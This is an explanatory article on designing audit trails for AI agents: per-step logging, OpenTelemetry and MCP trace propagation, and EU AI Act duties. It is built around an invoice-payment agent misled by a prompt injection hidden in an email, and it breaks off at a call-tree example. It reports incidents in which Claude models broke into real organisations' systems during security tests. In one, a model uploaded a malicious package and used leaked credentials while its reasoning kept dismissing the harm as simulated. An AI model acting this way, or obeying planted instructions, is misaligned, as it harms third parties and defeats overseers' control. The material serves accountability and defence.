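# Audit trails for AI agents: what to record, how to keep it, and how people review it

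## What an agent's audit trail is and who reads it

An audit trail is a durable record from which someone other than its author can reconstruct who did what, and with what authority. Banks and hospitals already keep audit trails, but AI agents have made them a concern for many more organisations. An *agent* is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing and calling tools, and those tools can delete files, send messages or move money. When something goes wrong, people have to find out which action caused it, what led to that action and whether anyone had permitted it. They can usually do so only if software recorded the agent's work as it happened.

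A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. A *tool call* is a request the agent makes to outside software during a run, such as a search or a payment, together with the result. The *transcript* is the ordered text of the run, including instructions, model output and tool calls. *Reasoning text* is output the model writes before it acts. It may not reflect what drove the action, even though it reads like an explanation.

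Engineers who run large websites use another format to follow one request through many servers. They call the linked record of one piece of work a *trace*, and each timed operation within it a *span*. An agent's run fits this format fairly well. The run is the trace, and each model call or tool call is a span with a start time, an end time and a pointer to the operation that started it.

### A payment to the wrong account

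Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and company rules require an employee to confirm any change of bank account by telephone. The agent reads an email from a supplier with an invoice for €48,200 attached. Below the signature, an intruder in the supplier's mailbox has added a few lines saying that the supplier has changed banks, giving a new account number, and claiming that the purchasing department has already confirmed the change. Security researchers call this a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in material that the agent should treat only as information.

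The agent queries the supplier database, which returns the old account number. It then asks a *sub-agent*, a second agent that works on part of the task and returns a result, to confirm that the invoice matches the purchase order. The sub-agent compares quantities and prices, finds that they agree and returns "verified". The agent pays €48,200 into the new account, and the payment software returns a success code. Three weeks later, the supplier calls to say it hasn't been paid.

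An engineer who searches this run for errors will find none. The database returned the right number, the sub-agent made the comparison the agent had requested, and the bank moved the money as instructed. The fault is in how the agent used the results. It replaced the account number from the database with one from an email, and it treated a check on prices as a check on the payee.

### How an audit trail differs from a debugging log and from monitoring

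An audit trail is for someone who reviews events afterward and may have no reason to trust the people involved. Developers write debugging logs for themselves, to find faults in code. They record what they expect to need and delete it when it takes up too much space. For the castings payment, such a log might hold a timestamp, a success code and the time the call took. Live monitoring is meant to catch trouble early enough for someone to step in, and a monitoring system can discard most of its data afterward.

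Much of the information such a reader needs is organisational. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to owners, approvals, waivers and limits on use. According to the paper, machine-learning teams' existing tools track code versions, datasets and test scores in detail, but often leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why.

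Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, apply the idea to agents and distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Accountability* is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system has *auditability* when it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. *Auditing* is reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence. A company can hire auditors after an incident, but it cannot add auditability then, because what the software failed to record can no longer be captured.

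The paper writes the verdict that an audit should reach as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*). Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* the context in which it occurred, *ν* the finding (comply or violate), *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the guarantee that the record is intact. Each element calls for its own kind of evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability. Applied to the castings payment, they come out like this:

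| Dimension | Auditor's question | Evidence in the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The payment, with its amount, account number and result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The sub-agent's check, and any blocked attempts, retries or approvals |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the action complied? | Whether an employee confirmed the new account by telephone |
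| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the person who set the task, through the agent, to the payment software |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Proof that nobody altered it after the supplier's call |

Policy checkability is probably the least familiar of these. An auditor who tests a rule against a record may find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if deciding a rule requires a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains that field, the rule is undecidable however many events the system logs. They call this "not a deep result", but it affects the manufacturer. If its log format has no field for a telephone confirmation, logging ten times as many entries will not show whether anyone made the call.

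The dimensions also depend on one another. The other four depend on integrity, because even a complete record is worth little if someone has quietly edited it. Nobody can check a policy against actions or phases that are missing from the record. The argument that five dimensions are enough depends on how the paper defines a verdict. Someone who wanted something else from an audit, such as an estimate of the damage, might well need a sixth.

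The framework's empirical support is uneven. An automated scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which the paper treats only as indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit. The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it executes, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including the time to write a signed record, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Delay is therefore a weak reason not to record tool calls. Aegis was less successful at recording who was responsible, because it captured the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain of delegation behind the call.

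### Four readers and their questions

The first reader of the record may be a person deciding whether to let the agent act. Some systems hold back risky actions until a person approves them. Aegis, for instance, can allow a call, block it or leave it pending for a human reviewer. The reviewer may have only a minute to decide. For the castings invoice, it would be most useful to show the two account numbers side by side, with a note that the new one came from an email.

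A triage reviewer works through a queue of runs that software has flagged as suspicious and decides which deserve a closer look. The reviewer needs to see why the software flagged each run and what the agent changed in the outside world, and has to be able to dismiss false alarms quickly.

The incident investigator starts from the harm and works backwards to find out how it happened and whether the same cause affected other runs. In one scenario that Ojewale and colleagues construct, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank must know which version of the model was serving customers at the time, with which prompt templates and settings, who had approved that deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration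 files and email threads. The scenario concerns the life of a model, from selection and training to deployment, and Nian and colleagues point out that the event types in Ojewale and colleagues' scheme do not cover tool calls, retries or delegation to sub-agents. An investigator at the manufacturer would need records of the tool calls to see how the money left, and deployment records to see who had given the agent authority to pay without a second signature.

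The outside auditor may be a regulator, an insurer or a customer's accountant. This reader wants to know whether the company followed its rules, often over many runs, and cannot rely on the company's word. The origin of the record therefore matters as much as its content. Nian and colleagues propose a scale of integrity that ranks digitally signed records highest, because a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

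A plain transcript may be enough for these readers when a run has five steps, but it serves all of them badly when the run is long. The approver and the triage reviewer have no time to read it, and the line that matters looks like all the others. The investigator has time, but the transcript gives the order of events without showing which ones depended on which. The email and the database result both precede the castings payment, so the investigator has to infer which of them supplied the account number. The sub-agent has its own transcript, and the main one may include only the word "verified" from it. If a manager approved the payment on a separate web page, the approval is missing from the transcript. An auditor has little reason to rely on a text file that any administrator could have edited. One structured record can serve all four people if software can draw a different view from it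 for each.

### Measuring how well flags work

The triage reviewer's queue is only as good as the flags that fill it, and four terms describe how good they are. *Base rate* is the share of all runs that contain the failure in question. *Recall* is the share of bad runs that the software flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of good runs that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged runs that are bad. Suppose that a company checks 1,000 runs, of which 50 are bad:

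| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate of failures is 5% (50 of 1,000), recall is 80% (40 of 50), and the false-positive rate is 10% (95 of 950). Precision is only about 30% (40 of 135), and it falls further as failures become rarer.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes remote biometric identification, or because it is connected with products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Paying ordinary invoices doesn't obviously fit either annex, so the Act may not require the manufacturer to keep logs, and it would then have to build its audit trail for its own reasons.

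*Article 12*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant.

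Both the provider and the deployer must keep the automatically generated logs. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. *Article 19*, in activeMind.legal's copy, requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's page on *Article 26* gives the same minimum for the deployer. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial-services law already requires. Each party's duty covers only the logs it controls. This limit could matter a good deal for agents, because a deployer whose sub-agent runs on another company's servers may hold only the request and the reply.

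Article 26 also obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove this. To prove it, a deployer needs to name the reviewer and document that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, how issues are escalated and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

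None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, without changing the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

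The amending regulation gives late technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and the logging standard is still missing. A draft, *prEN 18229-1* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication listed for 30 May 2027. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports had reached its final draft by June. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's quality portal, still listed both standards as under development in July. Once the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, systems that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. For now, companies can work only from a draft that may change.

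The draft is nonetheless more informative than the Act. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from automatic logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. An expected change that does not occur counts as an event, so a telephone confirmation that nobody made would count. Where harm is irreversible, logs must last until someone can identify and attribute it, so six months may be too short. But the draft's definition of harm covers injury, damage to health and interference with fundamental rights, and it is doubtful whether a company's loss of €48,200 would qualify.

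Some researchers think the usual logs will fall short of Article 12 even for clearly high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The castings payment is roughly this kind of failure. It is less certain whether the law requires records of roles, delegation and oversight, and regulators won't enforce either reading before December 2027.

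## What to record at each step

The AI Act leaves most companies to decide what a log entry should contain. For an agent, the natural unit to log is the step. In each step, software assembles text and sends it to the model, the model replies with a tool call, a rule or a person decides whether to allow the call, the tool runs, and its result becomes part of the model's next input. Something can go wrong at any of these points, and a reviewer can locate the fault only if the record covers all of them.

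### One step in order

The record of each step begins with the exact input the model received. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the user's request, and any emails, files and earlier tool results the software has added. The input can differ from the conversation the user sees on screen. In long runs, for instance, the software may replace older messages with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that compaction can coincide with abrupt changes in what a model says. Its researchers paused a run of nearly 1,900 actions at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged that they might shortly before the second compaction, but did so about 40% of the time just afterward.

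Without the exact input, an investigator can't establish what information the model had when it acted. At the manufacturer, an investigator would need to know whether the old account number was still in the input when the agent paid. If the software had dropped the database result to save space, much of the fault would lie with the software. Keeping every input can take less space than expected, because each one repeats most of the one before. Software can store each message once and record which messages went into each call.

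The record should also include the versions of the model and the prompt, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. These help an investigator work out whether a recent change caused the failure and which other runs it affected. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who had only the conversations, without the prompt version, would have had trouble tracing them to that change.

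The record should also list the tools available to the agent, so that a reviewer can tell whether it could have acted correctly. If the manufacturer's agent had no tool for requesting a telephone confirmation, the remedy is different than if it had one and didn't use it. The record should include each tool's description as well as its name, because an attacker can hide instructions in a description.

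A tool call consists of the tool's name and the arguments, which for a payment are the amount, the account number and the reference. Without the arguments, nobody can tell from the record where the agent sent the money. The software should log the arguments in the form it passed them to the tool, since the code between the model and the tool may have changed them.

For each tool call, such as a payment, the record should show who or what allowed it and with what authority. An entry such as "the system approved it" is too vague. If a rule allowed the call, the record should give the rule's version and the person responsible for it. If an employee approved it, the record should give the employee's identity and what the approval screen displayed. The record should also include the credentials the agent used and any calls the software blocked. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between credentials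 from the user, credentials from the developer, and an account the agent created for itself.

The raw result is the tool's full reply. An investigator needs it to decide whether the tool gave the agent bad information or the agent misused good information. A summary such as the sub-agent's "verified" isn't enough. The raw result can also differ from the input the model receives next. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the surrounding software doesn't pass it all the error messages. Comparing the raw result with the model's next input would expose that fault.

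A success code means only that the payment software accepted the request. The incident investigator also needs a record of the side effect, which is the change in the outside system, to work out what the damage is and whether it is continuing. Suppose the agent had also overwritten the account number in the supplier database. Next month's payment would then go to the intruder as well, and the payment tool's reply would not show the change.

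Finally, each operation needs a start and an end time. If the clocks agree, these timestamps show whether the approval came before or after the payment and how long the company had to recall the transfer. A later section covers missing timestamps. Each entry also carries identifiers, covered in the next section, that tie it to the rest of the run.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Companies can take some of these field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats and software for traces and other operational data. Its *semantic conventions* define shared field names and meanings, so a search for a model's name works the same way on data from different products. The names for generative AI begin with `gen_ai`.

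OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the basic structure with a coding assistant. An `invoke_agent` span covers all of the agent's work and contains a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. An `invoke_workflow` span can cover a larger process, such as a multi-agent customer-support pipeline. The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists this span among the additions in version 1.41 of the conventions. In the purchasing case, a workflow span for supplier payments could contain the purchasing agent's span, which would contain the database query, the sub-agent's work and the payment.

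OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require every agent span to record the operation's name and the model's provider as attributes. They also require the agent's name and version and the conversation's identifier when these are available. The recommended attributes include token counts, which measure how much text the model processed, and the name of the model that responded, which can differ from the model the software requested.

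OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives its lowest level, "opt-in", to content: the system prompt, the input and output messages, the tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Software that follows the conventions records none of it unless someone turns it on. The page gives sensible reasons for this. Prompts and outputs often contain personal or confidential data and can be very large. Storing them costs money, may conflict with regulations, and makes it harder to keep user data from operations staff who don't need to see it.

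But the default removes most of an auditor's evidence. The manufacturer's trace would show that the agent called the model several times, queried the database, started a sub-agent and made a payment, that every operation succeeded, and how long each took. It would contain neither account number, so nobody could use it to check a rule that payments must go to the account in the supplier database. Nian and colleagues would call the rule undecidable.

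OpenTelemetry describes three options: record no content, record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. It recommends the third for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. This option also suits an audit trail best, because the company can restrict access to the content without restricting access to the trace. But OpenTelemetry's page still has a "TODO" in place of a common way to record the references, so each company has to devise its own. Companies should also check for length limits, because the conventions let software filter or truncate messages. The intruder's lines were below the signature, where a limit might well cut them off.

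Even with everything turned on, the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no field for a permission decision, a side effect in an outside system, or a prompt's version, though it has one for the prompt's name. The field for a tool's result covers successful calls, while a failed call gets a short error category such as `timeout`. A company can add its own attributes, but other vendors' products may not be able to interpret them.

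The conventions are also unfinished. The project's pages marked them "Development", and a notice (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*) now sends readers to a separate repository for generative AI. That repository was created on 5 May 2026, according to its public record (OpenTelemetry, 2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the definitions moved there in June, with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions. The new repository kept the "Development" label and had no official release as of 21 August. The main repository now marks the old definitions as deprecated, but only because they have moved.

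As a result, a company's archive may mix old and new attribute names. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but the project told makers of existing software to keep producing the old version unless a user opts into the new one. Products also depart from the conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranked more than a dozen products. The ranking was Groves's personal judgement, and it placed several close to the standard. Some products replaced the standard names with their own, one stored every value as text, and another attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each its own. Such mismatches can make a dashboard show zeros without producing any error. A company that intends to rely on these traces should inspect the data its software emits and store the version of the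 conventions with each trace.

### A draft log format and a list of what to retain

OpenTelemetry designed its conventions for people who operate software. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for audits. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has a single author, and the IETF has not adopted it. This version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. Its legal sections need checking before anyone relies on them, because they still say the AI Act's logging duties start in August 2026, although the EU had already postponed them.

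Every record in the draft has 12 mandatory fields. Three identify the record, the session and the preceding record. Two give the agent's identity and version, and one gives the time. Three more give the action's type, details and outcome. The remaining three are the record's phase, a hash for detecting later changes, and a trust level, which expresses how well others have verified the agent's identity.

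The draft's most useful idea is the phase, which shows whether software wrote the record before, during or after the action. If the software logs that a rule blocked a payment only after the event, the entry can't prove that the rule was in force when the agent tried to pay. For high-risk systems, the draft therefore requires a record before any action that moves money. A payment would produce two records, one of the authorisation and one of the outcome.

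The draft's treatment of content is harder to defend for this purpose. It prohibits raw inputs and outputs in audit records and uses *hashes* instead. A hash is a short string computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can read the data back from it. In Sharif's worked example, a £500 transfer, the record shows the amount, the version of the payment policy and a confidence score of 0.97, but not the recipient, because the arguments appear only as a hash. A company that needs the originals has to keep them in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier. An auditor can then use the hash to confirm that the stored payment instruction is the one the agent sent. If the company never kept the original, the hash is little help in finding out where €48,200 went.

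Ezell and colleagues take the opposite position, arguing that developers and deployers should by default store complete inputs and outputs, both for the model and for other components, such as filters and the code that interprets the model's replies. Their list also includes reasoning text, timestamps, identifiers, system documentation and a log of changes to each version. For each tool interaction, it covers what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, the agent's instructions for using the tool, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after.

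The list comes from a framework of possible causes. System factors come from design and training, contextual factors include the task and the material the agent encounters, and cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Each item is included because it helps to test one or more of these explanations. The paper applies this to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which hidden instructions in an email could make the system reveal confidential data. An outsider can't tell from public information whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text. The argument is plausible, but the paper derives it from the framework and doesn't measure how much each item would help an investigator.

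| What to capture | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Opt-in | Optional hash | Complete input |
| Model and prompt versions | Model name; no field for prompt version | Agent version mandatory, model optional | Exact versions, system prompts and change logs |
| Tools on offer | Opt-in | Recommended in the session's first record | Tool versions and the instructions given to the agent |
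| Call and arguments | Tool name; arguments opt-in | Tool name and a hash of the arguments | Every attempted action |
| Permission decision | No field | Outcome mandatory, person optional | Output of guardrails; how the agent gained access |
| Raw result | Opt-in | Hash | Information returned, and errors |
| Side effect | No field | No field | State before, during and after |
| Time | Start and end of each span | Timestamp mandatory | Timestamps |

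None of the three includes the approver's identity as a standard part of every tool call, so a company has to add that field itself. Otherwise, the company can combine the three fairly easily by keeping small structured records for searching and putting the full content in a restricted store.

A company that records full content must decide how long to keep it. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the company can extend if an investigation begins, and longer storage where agents handle financial decisions or have access to users' accounts. They cite Anthropic's 30-day default, as of 2025, as an example of current practice. The supplier called three weeks after the payment, so a 30-day limit would have left the manufacturer little more than a week to find the right run and preserve it.

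### Reasoning text as evidence

Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep reasoning text, despite its limits as an explanation. Anthropic encountered those limits with three incidents it described on 30 July 2026. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to operational failures.

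Anthropic later withdrew that reading. It wrote that, in hindsight, it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic first compared the model's reasoning text with the evidence it had received by showing each tool result, on its own, to separate instances of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the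 model had clearly identified evidence as real in its reasoning text in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. The model could evidently recognise such evidence, at least when it saw each result on its own. Researchers could make this comparison only because they had the raw tool results as well as the model's comments on them.

The researchers then cut the transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted, and collected the model's answers. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. By action 250, about 15% did. Acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27% when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read. When the model had conceded some chance of harm and was asked why it was continuing, it fell back on saying that everything was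 simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%. These answers can't all be honest reports of one stable belief, and because they changed with the wording of the question, they can't show what the model really believed.

*Resampling* tests the explanation more directly. Researchers edit a transcript, restart the model from that point many times, and see whether its actions change. If a belief in the simulation was driving the attack, evidence against the simulation should have reduced it. When researchers added signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When they added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with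 the original upload route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its view of the environment therefore had some influence on its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Analyzing *activations*, the numerical values inside a model as it processes text, contributed less. Anthropic used one tool that describes activations in ordinary language and another that measures how closely they match the pattern that typically precedes a given word. The results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. But the first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second only scores single words. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It relied heavily on other models to classify the outputs, and it has more confidence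 in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

Reasoning text should therefore be logged as a record of what the model wrote, not as the reason for an action or as proof of permission. If the purchasing agent wrote "Purchasing has confirmed the new account" before paying, that sentence would be evidence that the agent repeated the email's claim, but not that anyone in purchasing had called to verify the account.

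There is still a strong case for keeping the model's reasoning. Anthropic found the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning largely by reading it. At action 81, for example, the model wrote that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet", and one action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. An investigator with only the tool calls would have seen a series of registration attempts. Investigators can also use the reasoning to distinguish failures that look alike from outside. Claude Opus 4.7, which was involved in another of the incidents, wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests a different remedy from the one Mythos 5 needs.

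Anthropic still trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Resampling also requires a complete transcript, since researchers can't restart a run from a point they didn't record. The text also creates risks, because it can contain anything confidential that the model has read and can persuade a reader, including an AI monitor, as a later section describes.

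### A full record of the payment

The table below shows what the manufacturer's record of the payment step might contain, with invented values. The last column assumes a basic application log with one line per call, giving the time, the tool's name, a status code and the duration. Application logs vary, and a careful payments team might well log the amount and the account number too.

| Field | Recorded value | In a basic log? |
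|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 7F3A, step 9, purchasing agent version 3.2 | No |
| Time | 9 September 2026, 10:42:07.318 to 10:42:08.204 UTC | Yes |
| Input | Reference to the stored messages, including the email (account ending 4471), the database result (account ending 0926) and the sub-agent's "verified" | No |
| Model | Model requested and model that responded, with exact versions and settings | No |
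| Prompt | Supplier-payment prompt, version 23, in use since 1 September | No |
| Tools on offer | `read_email`, `query_supplier`, `start_subagent` and `send_payment`, with their descriptions | No |
| Reasoning text | "Purchasing has confirmed the new account and the invoice is verified." | No |
| Call and arguments | `send_payment`: €48,200.00 to account ending 4471, invoice 20817 | Tool name only |
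| Permission decision | Allowed at 10:42:07.291 by payment rule 12, version 4 (approved supplier, under €50,000); rule owner: head of finance; no person reviewed the call | No |
| Telephone confirmation | Required for a new account; none on file | No |
| Raw result | `status: success`, with the bank's transfer reference | Status only |
| Side effect | Bank debited €48,200.00 at 10:44; supplier database still lists the account ending 0926 | No |

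An engineer reading the basic log would learn that a payment call succeeded in 886 milliseconds. The full record narrows the search for a cause. The old account number was in the input, so the software hadn't dropped it. The agent had no tool for requesting a telephone call. The payment rule checked the supplier and the amount but not the account number, and the head of finance can now change the rule. The supplier database is intact, so other payments that use the stored account number should still reach the supplier.

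Recording the missing telephone confirmation takes some extra work, because software doesn't normally log things that fail to happen. At the time of payment, the software has to check the company's call register for a confirmation and record that it found none. Recording the side effect also requires a separate query, in this case to the bank, because the transfer went through about two minutes after the payment tool replied.

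As with a plain transcript, the investigator still has to work out that the account number came from the email.

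## Linking records across tools, files and sub-agents

The email and the payment appear in the same transcript, but much of the other evidence is in separate logs kept by the supplier database, the sub-agent and the payment software, sometimes on other companies' machines. An investigator working back from the payment needs these records to be linked, showing both which operation started which and which data came from which. Tracing software routinely records the links between operations but rarely those between pieces of data.

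### How a trace crosses machines

Timestamps alone can't join records from separate machines, because a busy supplier database may answer several agents in the same second. Distributed tracing instead attaches identifiers to each request. The standard format comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, and its core is a single line:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

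| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | The next 32 characters | The whole piece of work; stays the same on every machine |
| Parent ID | The next 16 characters | The sender's current operation; changes with each hop |
| Flags | `01` | The sender may have recorded this operation |

Suppose the purchasing agent's run has the trace ID `0af7` and the span ID `a100` (both shortened here). To query the supplier database, the agent's software opens span `b200`, records `a100` as its parent, and sends `0af7` and `b200` to the tool server. The server opens its own span, `c300`, and records `b200` as the parent. If the server passes the query to another machine, it keeps the trace ID but puts `c300` in the parent field.

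The sub-agent joins the trace in the same way. The purchasing agent's software opens span `d400`, again under `a100`, and sends `0af7` and `d400` with the task. The sub-agent's work starts in span `e500`, whose parent is `d400`, and its model calls and tool calls are recorded under `e500`. Each machine sends its spans to a common store, which groups those with trace ID `0af7` and connects each to its parent, so no machine needs to hold the whole tree.

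A server that receives no trace header, or an invalid one, creates a new trace ID, so its records are kept but in a separate tree. Some services deliberately restart traces at their borders for privacy, although W3C asks vendors to keep this to a minimum. Trace IDs also don't verify who sent a request. Anyone who can reach a public service can send it forged IDs, and W3C warns that deliberate collisions could make monitoring data unusable.

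### What the Model Context Protocol carries

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between an agent's software and the servers that offer tools. Some of these messages pass between two programs on the same computer, without web headers to hold a trace ID. MCP therefore lets the message itself carry the ID, in a metadata field called `_meta`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July 2026, reserves three keys in that field: `traceparent`, `tracestate` (extra data for particular tracing products) and `baggage` (other named values that travel with the request). Senders can omit these keys, but any values they include must follow W3C's formats.

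Several products already worked this way. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change argued for fixed names because a developer who chose a different one, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, would break the trace. Cole has proposed the same convention for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explained that fixed names let a trace follow a tool call from the user's application to the server, and on to whatever the server calls, as a single tree.

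Whether client and server traces are linked depends on the software at both ends. According to Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, a tracing vendor's documentation, the two sides produce separate traces unless the developer passes the identifiers along. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has to patch the internals of version 1 of MCP's Python package to join them. Version 2 passes the identifiers automatically. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the Ruby package delivers the keys that carry the identifiers without changing them, but the developer still has to connect them to a tracing system. A company can check its own setup by making a call with a known trace ID and looking for the server's spans under it. The keys will probably stay optional for a while, since Model Context Protocol is aiming to release its next specification on 30 March 2027.

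The July release also removed sessions, whose identifiers companies could use to group entries in a server's log. Each request is now independent, and a tool that has to keep data between calls issues an explicit identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an argument. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this as better because the model can see the identifier. It should also help auditors, because a search of the logged arguments will find every call that used the same basket, even in different runs.

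Two other features of MCP could mislead a reviewer. When a tool needs confirmation from the user, the server replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. One approved payment can look like two attempts unless the record links the two calls. The names that clients and servers give in their messages are also unverified, and the specification warns against relying on them for security decisions. A log entry from "supplier-database" may have come from a server that someone else was running under that name.

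### Where the tree breaks

A call tree can connect two operations only if one started the other, directly or through a chain of calls. But agents can also affect one another without a call. One run may save a list of suppliers to a file on Monday, and another may read it on Thursday. Each run has its own trace ID, and neither run appears in the other's call tree. To connect them, the software that writes the file has to store its trace ID and span ID with the file, along with a hash of the contents. The software that reads the file then has to log which version it read. The same applies to each note that agents keep in shared memory for later runs.

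Queues cause a slightly different problem. A program may pick up a message hours after the sender has finished, or process fifty messages in one operation, while a span can have only one parent. Tracing formats such as OpenTelemetry's allow for *span links*, which point to operations in other traces, but the sender's identifiers have to travel with each message. MCP's extension for long tasks works in a similar way to a queue. The server answers with a handle, and the agent uses it to ask for the result later, so the handle belongs in the record. Messages between agents also need their senders' identifiers, particularly on a shared board where any number of agents may read them. (The next section covers tracing such messages to their writers.)

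Some tools drop the trace ID, and a bank is unlikely to return one. The investigator then needs another identifier that both sides kept. The manufacturer's payment record includes the bank's transfer reference, which is enough to find the matching entry at the bank.

No common format yet covers all of these routes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of work on agent provenance, found that few formats combine tool calls, memory reads and writes, messages between agents and changes in outside systems. It treats the lack of a unified format as a central open problem.

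### Working backwards through the call tree

Suppose every tool in the purchasing case passed the trace ID along. The investigator would see a tree like this, with the model calls left out:

```
purchasing agent, run 7F3A
├── read_email
├── query_supplier
│   └── supplier database: look up account
├── start_subagent
│   └── sub-agent: compare invoice with purchase order
└── send_payment
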